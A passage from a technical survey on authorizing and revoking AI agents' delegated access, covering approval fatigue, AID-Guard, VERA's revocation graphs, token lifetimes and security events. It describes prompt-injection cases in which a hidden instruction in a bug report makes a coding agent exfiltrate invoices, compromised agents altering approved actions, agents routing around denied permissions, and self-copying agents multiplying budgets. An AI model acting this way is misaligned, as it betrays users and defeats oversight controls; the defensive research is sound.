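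The repository must then enforce the details. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one summary to one recipient. The system records this permission correctly but issues a credential with the scope "send mail" and no limit on content or recipient. The mail service checks the credential properly and still lets the agent send anything to anyone.

Sharma and colleagues object that a request fixed in advance can't include values the agent discovers later. A Rich Authorization Request can specify a payment of $100 to Bob, but the amount of "a quarter of my balance" is unknown until the bank reports the balance. If the agent needs a new request for every such value, the user has to confirm every step. The format works well for Alice's bug fix, where the repository and branch are known at the start.

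### Narrow grants and approval fatigue

The narrower the grant, the more often the agent has to ask for something outside it. People who see too many of these requests tend to stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the tool's permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone isn't evidence of carelessness. In an Anthropic test reported by Hyrax, testers reviewed 1,053 dangerous commands and blocked 143, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands and missed 116. Anthropic published the results to support making automated review the default for several plans.

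Other studies help explain why people do so badly. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not give enough information. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script does.

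Software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) also said they gave up reviewing requests because of fatigue, time pressure or too much information. A long record of approvals is therefore weak evidence that a user trusts an agent with more access. In earlier usage data cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often, so experience doesn't simply make people less careful.

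People may review a whole plan better than they review individual prompts. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual prompts. Users may reject many plans because they are poor solutions rather than dangerous ones, but they do seem to read the plans. This favours asking Alice to approve one delegation for the bug fix, with its repository, branch and time limit on one screen, and interrupting her only for requests outside it. Zhou and Zhang similarly suggest reusing an approval for several tool calls that carry out the same decision.

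A refusal also needs to make clear what the user is refusing. *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents look for another way to do the task after a user denies a permission. That is useful if Alice objected to one tool, but if she objected to the change itself, she has to withdraw the delegation.

### Standing permissions for reversible tasks

Some tasks are too minor to be worth even one approval. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes standing permissions for low-stakes tasks that are easy to reverse. It contrasts drafting an email with sending it, and flagging a database entry with deleting the database.

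Under this approach, the coding agent could always create a draft branch in a practice repository, because anyone can delete the branch. A write to the main branch would still need Alice's approval, because it might start an automatic release to customers.

Reading a document leaves it unchanged, but once an agent has sent a customer list to an outside service, the disclosure cannot be undone. Standing permission to read is therefore safest for public material, or for agents that have no way to send the contents elsewhere. Standing permissions also bring back long periods of exposure, so they should still expire.

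### Misuse within a narrow grant

Suppose Alice's delegation is as narrow as possible. The coding agent can write only to the draft branch of the billing repository, and only for an hour. It reads a bug report that contains a hidden instruction and adds code that sends a copy of every invoice to an attacker. The repository checks the agent, the branch and the time, and accepts the change because all three are permitted. The narrow grant keeps the attacker out of the payroll, but only a code review would reveal the malicious code.

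Permitted actions can also be harmful in combination. An agent with permission to read customer records and post on a public bug tracker can publish the records. Splitting the permissions between two agents doesn't help if the agent that reads the records can pass them to the agent that posts.

To prevent this, the enforcement point has to keep a record of earlier actions. For example, a rule might forbid every agent on a task from posting publicly once any of them has read customer records. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called Bounded Agents that tracks a session's history and budgets and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. Its guarantee depends on adequate rules and on the system deciding on one action at a time.

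Shared limits, such as a budget of calls that several agents draw on, need the same kind of memory. Zhou and Zhang suggest reserving part of the limit before each action. If a task allows one purchase, the system reserves it for the first agent before that agent places the order, so the second agent can't buy anything. The system has to check the limit and make the reservation in a single step, or both agents could pass the check at the same moment.

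Delegation records can help limit harmful combinations of actions, because their parent links show which agents are working on the same task. But nobody can list every harmful combination in advance. Surapani and colleagues, who reviewed 89 sources, count limits on combined actions among the main unsolved problems in agent authorization.

### What AID-Guard adds

An approved action can also change between the approval and the moment it happens, or happen twice. Tong, Dai and Guo (2026), in *AID-Guard*, give the example of a user who approves one reimbursement email with a fixed recipient and attachment. A compromised agent could change the recipient just before sending. Or the email could go out but the confirmation get lost, so that the agent sends it again. AID-Guard handles the email as follows:

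1. The user approves a list of exact actions, including this email.
2. The agent proposes the email, and AID-Guard checks it against the list.
3. AID-Guard reserves one use of the approval and issues a capability that works once.
4. Just before sending, it checks again that the request and the state of the mail service match what the user approved.
5. If the confirmation gets lost, the use stays reserved. AID-Guard allows a replacement only after the mail service confirms that it didn't send the email and will reject the original if it arrives late.

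Tong and colleagues tested a prototype of AID-Guard in 210 trials with the test version of the payment service Stripe, and every outcome matched their prediction. They also tried to misuse actions that other defences had already approved, for example by changing or replaying the request. AID-Guard blocked all 20 attempts. Without it, 12 caused unsafe effects, four caused duplicates, and the service itself rejected the other four.

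Another test assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent. All 44 attacks succeeded without protection. AID-Guard blocked all 44 and allowed all 44 matching legitimate requests.

Tests with models choosing their own actions on AgentDojo revealed the cost:

| | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Qwen3 Max |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe effects in 144 attack runs, unprotected | 1 | 7 |
| Unsafe effects in 144 attack runs, with AID-Guard | 0 | 0 |
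| Ordinary tasks completed out of 48, unprotected | 41 | 42 |
| Ordinary tasks completed out of 48, with AID-Guard | 20 | 25 |

The completion rate fell by 43.8 percentage points for DeepSeek and 35.4 for Qwen. In most of the additional failures, the agent called a permitted tool with values slightly different from those on the list. On DeepSeek, a much simpler defence that marks untrusted text also allowed no unsafe effects, and the model still completed 41 ordinary tasks. AID-Guard has a clearer advantage when the attacker controls the agent, because it doesn't depend on the model noticing the attack.

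Agents completed more tasks when Tong and colleagues reran the tests with looser approvals, which accepted a range of values and allowed three uses. DeepSeek completed 22 tasks, compared with 12 under the strict version in the same rerun, and Qwen completed 26, compared with 17. None of the 864 attack runs across the versions had an unsafe effect. The prototype more than doubled the median time for an action, from 2.9 seconds to 6.8.

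These results depend on the approved list being right. Tong and colleagues built it from the benchmark's own reference solutions, so they did not test whether a user or a model could write a suitable list. AID-Guard also doesn't check whether the approved actions are harmful together. In the AgentDojo runs, it allowed 12 calls that were the first steps of an attack, because they only listed or read chat channels and the real task needed the same calls. It blocked the later steps, which were not on the list. If the user's task had also included posting a message with the same content to the same recipient, AID-Guard would have had no basis for blocking the attack.

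### When a changed agent needs fresh authorization

Alice approved her planner as it was at 10:38. If its developer installs a new model at noon, or the planner saves a rule it found in a stranger's bug report, the agent using her delegation is no longer quite the one she approved. Requiring her to approve it again after every change would bring back approval fatigue.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose fixing two things when the user makes the grant. The transition envelope lists the kinds of change that the grant survives, and any other kind suspends it. The effect ceiling is the most the agent may ever do under the grant. Below the ceiling, the agent's active permissions can shrink freely and can grow if the agent meets conditions in the grant:

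```
active permissions = proposed permissions ∩ ceiling
```

An agent with a hundred successful bug fixes might get more of what Alice has already allowed, but never anything beyond the ceiling, which only a new grant from the user can raise. Zhang and Zhang insist on this limit because an agent often produces the evidence of its own success, such as test results.

They describe six kinds of change. The examples here apply them to the coding agent:

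| What changes | Example | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|
| Model, instructions or memory | The developer installs a new model | Check the agent again and continue only if the grant allows this kind of change |
| Tools or access | The agent gets a network connection | Recalculate its permissions and request a new grant if needed |
| Delegation | The agent starts a sub-agent | Give the sub-agent narrower authority for its part of the task |
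| Phase of the task | The agent moves from testing the fix to releasing it | Require an explicit step before the new phase |
| Sources it trusts | Text from a bug report becomes a lasting instruction | Track where the text came from and review it before important actions |
| Safeguards | Somebody turns off the sandbox | Stop until someone with authority outside the agent approves |

The change of phase is easy to miss because the agent itself does not change. A fingerprint of the model and its settings, like the optional one in Nelson's delegation records, would not detect it.

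Zhang and Zhang prove that no change to the agent can take its effects beyond the ceilings users have set. The proof requires the enforcement point to intercept every protected action, to be outside the agent's control, and never to underestimate what an action might do. It also requires delegated authority to stay within a user's ceiling. Zhang and Zhang haven't measured how often agents change in these ways or how many harmless changes would suspend a grant.

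*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) suggests comparing what the agent can do before and after a change. A small edit to a settings file can matter a lot if a permission depends on it, while a large change elsewhere may not affect access.

Agents that modify their own code also pose a problem, because one agent can turn into several. Suppose Alice lets an agent spend $100 on testing, and it creates three improved copies of itself. If each copy inherits the full $100, they can spend $300 between them. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) therefore treats all versions running at once as sharing the original authority, so a new copy's budget must come from what remains of the $100.

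## Which agents lose access when a delegation is withdrawn

At 10:45, Alice decides that the reader agent no longer needs her design document, so she withdraws her planner's delegation to the reader. The reader also works for Bob's planner, and it may have passed part of the job to another agent. Before any enforcement point can act on her decision, the company's software has to work out which agents should lose which permissions.

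### Four things to withdraw

A person who wants to end an agent's access may mean any of four things:

| What to withdraw | When someone would want this | What should stop |
|---|---|---|
| A credential | Somebody has copied the reader's token | Requests that use that token |
| An agent | A malicious document has taken over the reader | Everything the reader does, for anyone |
| One delegation | Alice's job no longer needs the reader | Whatever depends on that delegation |
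| Everything from one root principal | Alice leaves the company | All work that depends on Alice's authority |

All four have nearly the same effect when an agent has one token and does one job for one person, but their effects differ once people share agents or agents delegate to each other.

A shared static key can only be withdrawn as a whole. Cancelling a key such as team-7 cuts off everyone who uses it, because the key isn't tied to a particular agent, job or person's work.

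A person's own OAuth token has the same fault when they paste it into an agent's prompt. *Delegated Authority Evaluations v1.0 Preview* (2026), a working-group report from the Decentralized Identity Foundation (DIF), describes this practice as increasingly common. Giving each agent its own token helps, but OAuth has no built-in way to withdraw a whole chain of delegations.

Database systems treat each grant separately. In an example from the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used database, A and B both grant C the same privilege. A can withdraw only A's own grant, so C keeps the privilege through B. The CASCADE option also withdraws privileges that the affected user has passed on, but other users may keep a privilege that they also received by another route, according to the manual page *REVOKE(7)*.

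### VERA's rule

*VERA* (Liu, Yu and Jiang, 2026) applies the same idea to agents that work across several organizations. VERA is a software layer that works alongside an existing agent framework, records signed delegations and works out the effect of withdrawing one. An agent stays authorized while at least one valid path of delegations leads to it from a root. A path is valid if every delegation on it has a genuine signature and has not been revoked.

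The rule needs four terms:

- *G* is the graph, with agents as nodes and each delegation as an edge from the delegator to the delegate.
- The roots are the starting points that services already trust, here Alice and Bob.
- reach(*G*) is the set of nodes that someone can get to from a root by following edges forward.
- *e* is the edge that somebody withdraws.

The agents that lose their authority are those in reach before the withdrawal but not after it:

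```
lost(e) = reach(G) − reach(G without e)
```

An agent loses its authority exactly when every path to it from a root uses the withdrawn delegation *e*. If every path uses *e*, removing *e* breaks them all, so no root can reach the agent. If some path doesn't use *e*, that path is still there after the removal, so the agent keeps its authority.

The graph must not contain loops, so when a workflow repeats a step, VERA records each run as a separate event.

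Systems differ on who may withdraw a delegation further down the chain. In PostgreSQL, Alice could not directly withdraw what her planner granted to the reader. She would have to withdraw the planner's right to grant it, using CASCADE. UCAN, a specification for signed capabilities that holders can delegate, lets anyone earlier in the chain withdraw a later delegation. In VERA, the organization that runs the delegating agent must sign the withdrawal.

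### The algorithm on a shared reader

Computing the set takes two searches of the graph, one with the edge and one without it:

```
reach(roots, edges):
    found    = all roots
    to_visit = all roots
    while to_visit is not empty:
        take a node p out of to_visit
        for each edge p -> c:
            if c is not in found:
                add c to found and to to_visit
    return found

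before = reach(roots, edges)
after  = reach(roots, edges without e)
lost   = before − after
```

Each search visits every node and edge at most once, so the time grows in proportion to the size of the graph. Liu, Yu and Jiang measured a median time of 2.15 milliseconds on generated graphs of 2,000 agents.

Suppose that the reader, unlike in the earlier records, may delegate further. It has asked a translator agent, which another company runs, to translate some passages:

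```
Alice --> Alice's planner --> coding agent
                          --> reader agent --> translator agent
Bob   --> Bob's planner   --> reader agent
```

| Delegation withdrawn | Agents still in reach | Agents that lose their authority |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's planner to the reader | All five | None |
| Alice to her planner | Bob's planner, reader, translator | Alice's planner, coding agent |
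| Reader to the translator | Both planners, coding agent, reader | Translator |

In the first row, the reader and translator both survive because a path still runs to them from Bob.

### Removing too many agents or too few

A simpler method is to cut the whole subtree: the delegate and every agent below it. If Alice's planner withdraws its delegation to the reader, this method stops both the reader and the translator, which interrupts Bob's job. Liu, Yu and Jiang call this error over-revocation. It naturally results when a system gives each agent a single parent, and they say the Agent Passport System, an IETF draft, does this.

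The opposite error, under-revocation, leaves agents with access they should have lost. Suppose Bob's planner isn't using the reader, so the reader and the translator both depend on Alice. Withdrawing the delegation to Alice's planner should stop both. But if the company's software follows delegations only as far as its own agents, it stops the reader but not the translator. Existing tools often have similar limits. For example, OAuth revocation happens at the server that issued the token, and deleting a role assignment in the container platform Kubernetes affects only one part of a cluster.

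Two withdrawals at once can cause under-revocation even in software that handles each one correctly. Suppose Alice's planner and Bob's planner both withdraw their delegations to the reader:

```
lost(Alice's planner -> reader)  =  nobody, because Bob's path remains
lost(Bob's planner -> reader)    =  nobody, because Alice's path remains
lost(both together)              =  reader, translator
```

Software that checks each withdrawal separately against the original graph and then combines the results will revoke nobody. This mistake could easily happen when a company closes a project or responds to a stolen key and sends out many revocations together. To avoid it, the software has to either remove both edges before the second search or handle the withdrawals one at a time, deleting the first edge from the graph before it considers the second.

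Liu, Yu and Jiang tested 39,991 sets of two to four withdrawals on randomly generated graphs. Working out which agents lose access from each withdrawal separately, then combining the results, missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sets. This method missed an average of 0.24 agents per set and at most five.

### The evidence for VERA

The main test used LangGraph, a framework for building multi-agent workflows. Liu, Yu and Jiang ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, which gave 500 traces and 2,000 signed delegations. In 13 of the 25 combinations, at least one agent had several delegators. In eight, agents from different organizations shared an agent.

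They then replayed 1,960 withdrawals of a single delegation under different rules. In 320 of these, the affected agent still had another delegator:

| Rule | Withdrawals with exactly the right result | Shared agents kept, out of 320 |
|---|---|---|
| VERA's rule | 100% | 320 |
| Check every agent again with the complete graph | 100% | 320 |
| Cut the whole subtree | 35.7% | 0 |
| Stop at the organization's boundary | 49.0% | Not reported |
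| Disable the agent | Not reported | 0 |

VERA's perfect score was expected, because its formula also defined the right answer. The other rows are more useful because they show how often simpler rules give a different answer. Stopping the withdrawal at the organization's boundary left some authority in place in all 880 cases where it should have affected another organization.

The 20 repetitions of each combination were deterministic, so the 320 cases probably include only 16 distinct ones, and the 1,960 withdrawals only 98. LangGraph ran the workflows, but the researchers designed them, so 13 out of 25 is not an estimate of how often companies share agents.

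The generated graphs don't provide that estimate either. In one family, with 100 to 2,000 agents, cutting the subtree removed too many agents every time, with an average excess of about 6 to about 80. The error can get this large in graphs where sharing is common, but how common it is in these graphs depends on the generator.

The nearest thing to field data is a set of 47 graphs that Liu, Yu and Jiang extracted from the code of 28 LangGraph applications written by other developers. In 31 of the graphs, at least one agent had more than one incoming edge. But the edges only show the order in which steps can run, so an agent with two incoming edges hasn't necessarily received authority from both sources. Most of the graphs contained loops, and only 18 were suitable for replay as a result. The researchers did not observe any real revocations.

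### Reachability for each permission

In the first row of the example, the reader keeps its authority because of Bob. But if Bob's planner asked it only to read a price list, the reader should stay active for that job and immediately lose access to the design document. A search of the plain graph misses this because it checks only whether a path leads to the reader, not what that path allows.

The repair is to run the search separately for each permission, using only the delegations that cover it:

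| Permission | Who delegates it to the reader | After Alice's planner withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice design | Alice's planner | No path, so the reader loses it |
| Read the price list | Bob's planner | Path from Bob, so the reader keeps it |

UCAN's specification has an example with the same structure. Dan receives permissions X and Y from Carol, and Y and Z from a different Bob. He passes all three to Erin. If somebody revokes Carol's delegation to Dan, Erin loses X but keeps Y and Z, because this Bob's delegation still covers them.

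VERA has the information for this. Its signed events include the resource and the action, and its correctness result is about a list of agents for one permission. But the formula doesn't include permissions, so a developer who applied it to the plain graph would leave the reader with access to Alice's document.

### When Bob has the same permission

A shared reader can still cause a mix-up in access checks, even with a separate search for each permission. If Bob may also read the design document, and his planner has asked the same reader for a separate summary, the reader still has a path through Bob after the delegation for Alice's job is withdrawn. It could then carry on with her job.

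*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) addresses the case where a company withdraws all authority that came from one root. Suppose a worker serves both Alice and Bob, and Alice's authority is withdrawn. Stopping the worker would interrupt Bob's job. Keeping it running without changing the basis for its work could "launder" Alice's authority, because her job would continue under cover of Bob's permission. The protocol therefore records whose authority each piece of work uses. When Alice's authority ends, work that uses it must stop or switch to other current authority that is sufficient without hers. A switch requires a new authorization decision and must not change the remaining operation. A sub-agent doesn't switch automatically when its parent does.

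Delegation records separate the jobs more simply, because each record belongs to only one job. If the reader passes part of Alice's job to the translator, the new record's parent is del-1042, the reader's record from Alice's planner. Withdrawing del-1042 can then safely cut everything below it, because Bob's records are on another branch. The same cut would cause over-revocation if the nodes were agents shared by several jobs. However, using records this way means the translator needs a separate delegation for each job.

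Parent records also prevent old authority from coming back by accident. Suppose Alice withdraws her delegation to the planner and later makes a new, narrower one. VERA's graph still contains the planner's old edge to the coding agent, which nobody revoked, so the coding agent regains access. With parent records, the coding agent's old delegation still depends on the one Alice withdrew, so the planner has to delegate to it again before it regains access.

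### When another path should not help

VERA's rule assumes that Alice has no objection to the reader itself. If a malicious document has taken over the reader, Bob's delegation does not justify keeping it running.

Cramer and Casini, in *Postulates for Revocation Schemes*, argue that the right method depends on the reason for the revocation. They build on a 2001 classification with three choices:

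| Choice | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Grants from other people | Weak: they survive | Strong: the revocation overrides them |
| Permissions the delegate passed on | Local: they survive | Global: they end too |
| Later grants | Delete: a new grant restores access | Negative: a block overrides new grants |

VERA's revocation rule is weak and global, and a new delegation can restore access, which suits the end of a job. If an agent is compromised, the revocation should be strong and include a block, so that Bob's planner can't delegate to it again. Alice probably shouldn't have this power over Bob's work, but a security administrator should. Cramer and Casini would use a block for every strong revocation. If the administrator turns out to be untrustworthy, lifting the block restores the original delegations, whereas deletion would have destroyed them.

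In their example of a local revocation, an employee moves to another position, and it makes sense to keep the permissions she gave to others. Keeping permissions is harder when she gave them to agents, because an agent's authority has to trace back to a person who still has access. If Alice sets up an agent to check invoices every night and she later changes teams, someone still on her old team has to take over as the agent's root principal.

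### Permissions that need several approvers

VERA treats any one delegator as enough to authorize an agent, but some permissions need several people to agree. Suppose a release agent may send new software to customers only if two of Alice, Bob and Carol approve. Alice and Bob approve, and then Alice withdraws her approval. VERA's search would still find a path from Bob and leave the release agent authorized with a single approval. Liu, Yu and Jiang say such policies need a different formula.

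The overlay model for access checks in Ibrahim and Li's *Overlaying Governance* (2026) checks group approval only before the system adds a delegation to the graph. If a group member later withdraws approval, the delegation stays in the graph unless other software recounts the approvals and deletes it.

Zhu and Wang's protocol can represent such a policy directly. It lists every smallest set of roots whose authority is enough:

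```
release = {Alice, Bob} or {Alice, Carol} or {Bob, Carol}
```

The protocol also records which set the agent is using. When Alice withdraws, only {Bob, Carol} remains. If Carol has approved as well, the release can switch to that set and continue. Otherwise it must stop. The same notation covers VERA's rule, where each set contains one root, and a rule requiring everyone to agree, where there is only one set.

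### Why a list of current access is not enough

*ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) shows that a record of current access is not enough to determine which agents should lose access when a delegation is withdrawn. Suppose Alice delegates to her planner, which delegates to the reader. In a second case, she has also delegated to the reader directly. The same agents have the same access in both cases, but if Alice withdraws her delegation to the planner, the reader should lose access only in the first.

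The number of such cases grows quickly. For ten agents and one permission, Choi and colleagues' result implies that at least 2^45 sets of grants, about 35 trillion, can match in who can reach whom and still require different decisions later. The system must therefore keep the direct grants. This needs little storage, since recording which set applies takes only 45 bits in this example. A rule that keeps only one delegator per agent discards direct grants and so loses the alternative path.

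An agent's own notes are a poor substitute for the stored grants. Choi and colleagues gave two models 96 pairs of similar histories that required opposite answers after the same revocation. With an exact record of the grants, Qwen3.6 got both answers right for 94 pairs and Gemma 4 for 88. When the models used notes they had kept in a limited memory, they got 57 and 61 pairs right, respectively.

### Checking the result in another company

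The translator's company may not want to rely on an unexplained message that certain agents have lost their authority. VERA lets a service check the claim without contacting a central server at that moment. The service needs:

- the public keys of the organizations that sign delegations, which it must obtain beforehand
- the signed log of revocations up to a known point
- a signed list of all the agents that had the permission before the withdrawal
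- for each agent that keeps the permission, a signed path from a root with no revoked delegation
- for each agent that loses it, a complete signed list of the delegations it has accepted

Every agent must appear in exactly one of the two groups. Every unrevoked delegation to an agent that loses the permission must come from another agent in the same group. Suppose Alice withdraws her delegation to the planner. The planner's list contains only that delegation, and the coding agent's list contains one from the planner, which is also losing its authority. The claims that both agents lose the permission therefore pass.

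The complete lists prevent someone from cutting off the reader by showing the service the revoked delegation from Alice's planner and leaving out the valid one from Bob's. The reader's own organization has signed a list that includes both, so the omission is detectable. In the LangGraph test, the checker rejected all 260 attempts to leave out a delegation and all 500 revocations with an unauthorized signer.

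Checking the proof for 2,000 agents took a median of 464 milliseconds, almost all of it spent on signatures. A service does this once for each revocation it receives, not for every request. The proof was about two-thirds the size of the full graph data, so it still reveals a good deal about one company's agents to another. The organizations also have to agree on who compiles and signs the list of all the agents, and that party needs to see everyone's delegations. If an organization signs lists that contradict each other, VERA does not resolve the conflict.

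The check is also exact only for the part of the log the service has received. If the service's copy ends at 10:44, the reader still passes the check after Alice's withdrawal at 10:45.

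## How long authority survives after revocation

At 10:45, Alice withdraws her delegation to the planner. The planner and every agent below it should lose access, because Bob's planner isn't using the reader today. The delegation service immediately marks the record as revoked. But the translator still has a signed token for Alice's design document, and a document server that checks only the signature and expiry time will keep accepting it until it expires.

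API Evangelist (2026) quotes a description of a revoked but unexpired token as "cryptographically valid and operationally unauthorized". Nobody can take back the signature on a token that somebody else holds, so to refuse the token before it expires, the document server needs newer information than the token contains.

### Calculating the worst-case delay

Four things can add to the delay:

- Propagation time is how long the withdrawal takes to reach the server that issues tokens. Until then, the server may issue new ones.
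- The token lifetime is how long a token works after its issue.
- Clock error is the difference between the issuer's clock and the service's. A service whose clock is 30 seconds slow accepts an expired token for another 30 seconds.
- A cached decision is an earlier "yes" that the service reuses for a while instead of checking again.

In the worst case, these follow one after another. The authorization server issues a token just before it receives the withdrawal. The document server accepts the token at the last moment its slow clock allows, then reuses that decision until the cache entry runs out. With invented values:

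```
delay = propagation + token lifetime + clock error + cached decision
      = 30 s        + 10 min         + 30 s        + 1 min
      = 12 min
```

The document server could therefore still accept a request just before 10:57. If it discarded each cached decision no later than the expiry of the token it was based on, the cutoff would be 10:56.

After revocation, work may continue past the last request that the service accepts. An export that starts at 10:56 could run for an hour if the service checks authorization only at the start.

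### Ten-minute tokens over three delegations

Three delegations lead from Alice to the translator. Suppose the planner and the reader can create tokens for the next agent without contacting the authorization server, and each token lasts ten minutes from its creation. The planner gets its last token at 10:45, just before the withdrawal. It waits until that token has almost expired before delegating to the reader, and the reader does the same with the translator.

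| Token | Latest creation | Expiry with a fresh ten minutes | Expiry no later than the parent's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's | 10:45 | 10:55 | 10:55 |
| Reader's | 10:55 | 11:05 | 10:55 |
| Translator's | 11:05 | 11:15 | 10:55 |

If each new token gets a full lifetime, the tokens alone keep Alice's authority in effect for 30 minutes after revocation. The other delays bring the total to 32 minutes. If agents could keep delegating without limit, her authority might never end, even though every token was short-lived.

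The last column applies a simple rule, that a child token must not expire after its parent:

```
translator's expiry ≤ reader's expiry ≤ planner's expiry
```

The planner's expiry then limits the whole chain, so the worst case stays at 12 minutes however many agents there are. The latest creation times for the reader and translator no longer apply in that column, because any child token created after 10:55 would be useless.

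AgentCap and the draft by Li and colleagues both require a delegated token to expire no later than the token it came from. OAuth's token exchange standard leaves enforcement of this rule to the authorization server's policy. Transaction tokens may outlast the access token they came from, which is one reason to keep them very short-lived. The rule has a small drawback. If a planner delegates nine minutes into the life of a ten-minute token, the reader agent has only one minute to work, so the planner should renew its own token first.

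### Waiting for tokens to expire

The simplest way to end access is to stop renewing tokens, because nobody has to notify the document server. If 200 agents use that server, ten-minute tokens require about 20 renewals a minute. Five-minute tokens would reduce the worst-case delay between revocation and loss of access from 12 minutes to 7, but double the renewals.

Token expiry still ends an agent's access when the network fails, because an agent that can't reach the authorization server can't renew its token. But this also cuts off agents whose delegations are still valid.

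The accuracy of the calculation depends on the clocks. Zhu and Wang accept expiry as evidence that authority has ended only if the time comes from an authenticated source and there are stated limits on clock error and propagation.

### Revoking a token through OAuth

OAuth also has a standard way to cancel a token early, RFC 7009. Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu (2013), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation*, define a request that an application sends to the authorization server. Leaving out the application's own login details, the translator's request might be:

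```
POST /revoke HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example.com

token=(the translator's refresh token)&token_type_hint=refresh_token
```

Revoking each token takes one request, so the load is small. If the server returns error 503 (unavailable), the application must assume that the token still exists and may try again later.

RFC 7009 requires authorization servers to support revocation of refresh tokens but only recommends it for access tokens. Revoking a refresh token may therefore prevent renewal but leave the current access token working. Even if the authorization server revokes both, a document server that checks signatures locally needs a further message to detect the revocation, and RFC 7009 doesn't define one. The document server could therefore still accept the access token for up to 12 minutes after revocation.

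The method also depends on the application that the token belongs to, because the authorization server accepts a revocation request only from that application. The planner therefore can't cancel the reader's token, and a hijacked reader can't be relied on to cancel its own. Alice or an administrator would have to use another control that the server provides.

*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a way for a security tool or identity provider to request that an authorization server revoke all of a user's tokens and require a new login. This would suit a stolen account, but it is too broad for Alice, who wants to end one job. The proposal is an individual IETF draft, and its February 2026 version had an expiry date of 29 August.

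### Checking the record on every request

The document server can instead look up the delegation each time an agent makes a request. The token's lifetime then no longer matters:

```
delay = propagation + cached decision = 30 s + 1 min = 90 s
```

Propagation here means the time a withdrawal takes to reach the copy of the record that the document server reads. Without a cache, the delay is only 30 seconds, but the 200 agents cause 6,000 lookups a minute. With a one-minute cache, lookups fall to about 200 a minute if each agent keeps making the same kind of request.

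When the document server can't reach the record store, it could refuse requests, accept them unchecked, or reuse old decisions until the connection returns. Reusing old decisions adds the length of the outage to the delay between a revocation and its enforcement.

### Sending security events

A fourth method is to notify services when something changes. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) defines how one system sends signed security events to another. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines some of those events, such as the end of a session or a change to a token's contents. The OpenID Foundation (2025) approved both as final specifications in September 2025.

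For Alice's document, the process might be:

1. The document server sets up a stream with the company's login service and requests the types of event it can act on.
2. Alice withdraws her delegation, and the login service signs an event for session s1, the reader's session.
3. The login service pushes the event to the document server, or holds it until the document server next asks for new events.
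4. The document server verifies the signature and ends the session.

With invented values and a shortened event name, the event might contain:

```
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "https://docs.example.com",
  "jti": "event-88",
  "iat": 1796294720,
  "sub_id": { "format": "opaque", "id": "s1" },
  "events": {
    "session-revoked": { "event_timestamp": 1796294700 }
  }
}
```

The "event_timestamp" field records when the session ended, and "iat" records when the login service created the event, 20 seconds later. The difference shows how much of the delay came before sending. In the sample events in Cappalli and Tulshibagwale's specification, the gap is 168 seconds, although those values are only illustrations.

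There is no event type for a withdrawn delegation, so the login service has to work out which sessions depended on it. The framework also lets each receiver decide how to respond in step 4, so one company may end the session immediately while another only logs the event. Companies that rely on each other should agree on the response beforehand.

The load is low because each change requires only one message to each affected service. The main danger is losing an event. Alice rarely withdraws delegations, so a broken stream can look the same as a quiet one. The sender should hold events for later while a stream is paused, though it may drop some, and it keeps none while the stream is disabled.

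The sender may also pause, disable or delete a stream if the receiver seems inactive for longer than the sender's inactivity limit. With push delivery, receiving events doesn't count as activity, so the receiver has to contact the sender's management service from time to time to keep the stream running.

To detect a silent failure, the document server can request a test event. If none arrives within a reasonable time, it can switch to live checks. Even with test events every five minutes, a withdrawal could go unnoticed for five minutes or more.

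The separate specification for how different products should work together is also unfinished. The OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed OpenID CAEP Interoperability Profile Final Specification* (2026) covers that document, but in September 2026 the working group decided to revise it and restart its reviews.

The table compares the methods, using the same invented values:

| Method | Worst-case delay | Load | When the network fails |
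|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | 12 minutes | 20 renewals a minute | Old tokens work until they expire, then all agents stop |
| RFC 7009 | 12 minutes at a service that checks tokens locally | One request per token | The application must assume the token still exists |
| Live check | 90 seconds, or 30 without a cache | 200 to 6,000 lookups a minute | The service refuses everyone or accepts unchecked requests |
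| Security events | Delivery and processing time, or 12 minutes if the event is lost | One message per change for each service | The sender may hold or lose the event |

Ten-minute tokens and security events work well together for requests that don't justify a live check. The events end most access before the tokens expire, and expiry limits the damage if an event is lost.

### Work that continues without a token

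All four methods stop an agent from making new requests, but the agent may already have handed work to other systems. Suppose Alice leaves the company at 17:00. At 16:50, her coding agent reserved a slot with the release service, which sends new software to customers, and put a release request in a queue.

At 16:50, a release service authorizes an agent's request, which then waits in a queue with a slot reserved for it. An administrator cancels the task, revokes the agent's token and confirms that its process has exited. At 17:10, a separate program takes the request from the queue and uses the slot. The release goes out although the agent no longer exists, because the release service did not check authorization again after 16:50.

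Zhu and Wang use a similar case to show that none of the administrator's three checks proves that Alice's authority has ended. Scheduled jobs, webhooks (automatic calls triggered by an event) and automatic retries can cause the same problem. Cancelling a task through MCP or A2A (a protocol for communication between agents) doesn't guarantee that the work behind it has stopped.

### How Zhu and Wang's protocol works

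To end all the authority that comes from one root principal, Zhu and Wang's protocol divides that authority into numbered periods called epochs. If Alice is in epoch 7, every piece of work that depends on her authority carries that number. When she leaves, the protocol runs as follows:

1. **Retire the epoch.** The company's central ledger marks epoch 7 as retired. In the same step, it fixes the list of services that could still act on Alice's authority and the list of messages already on their way between them.
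2. **Stop new grants.** From that moment, nobody can issue, delegate, renew or widen authority under epoch 7. Existing work can still act.
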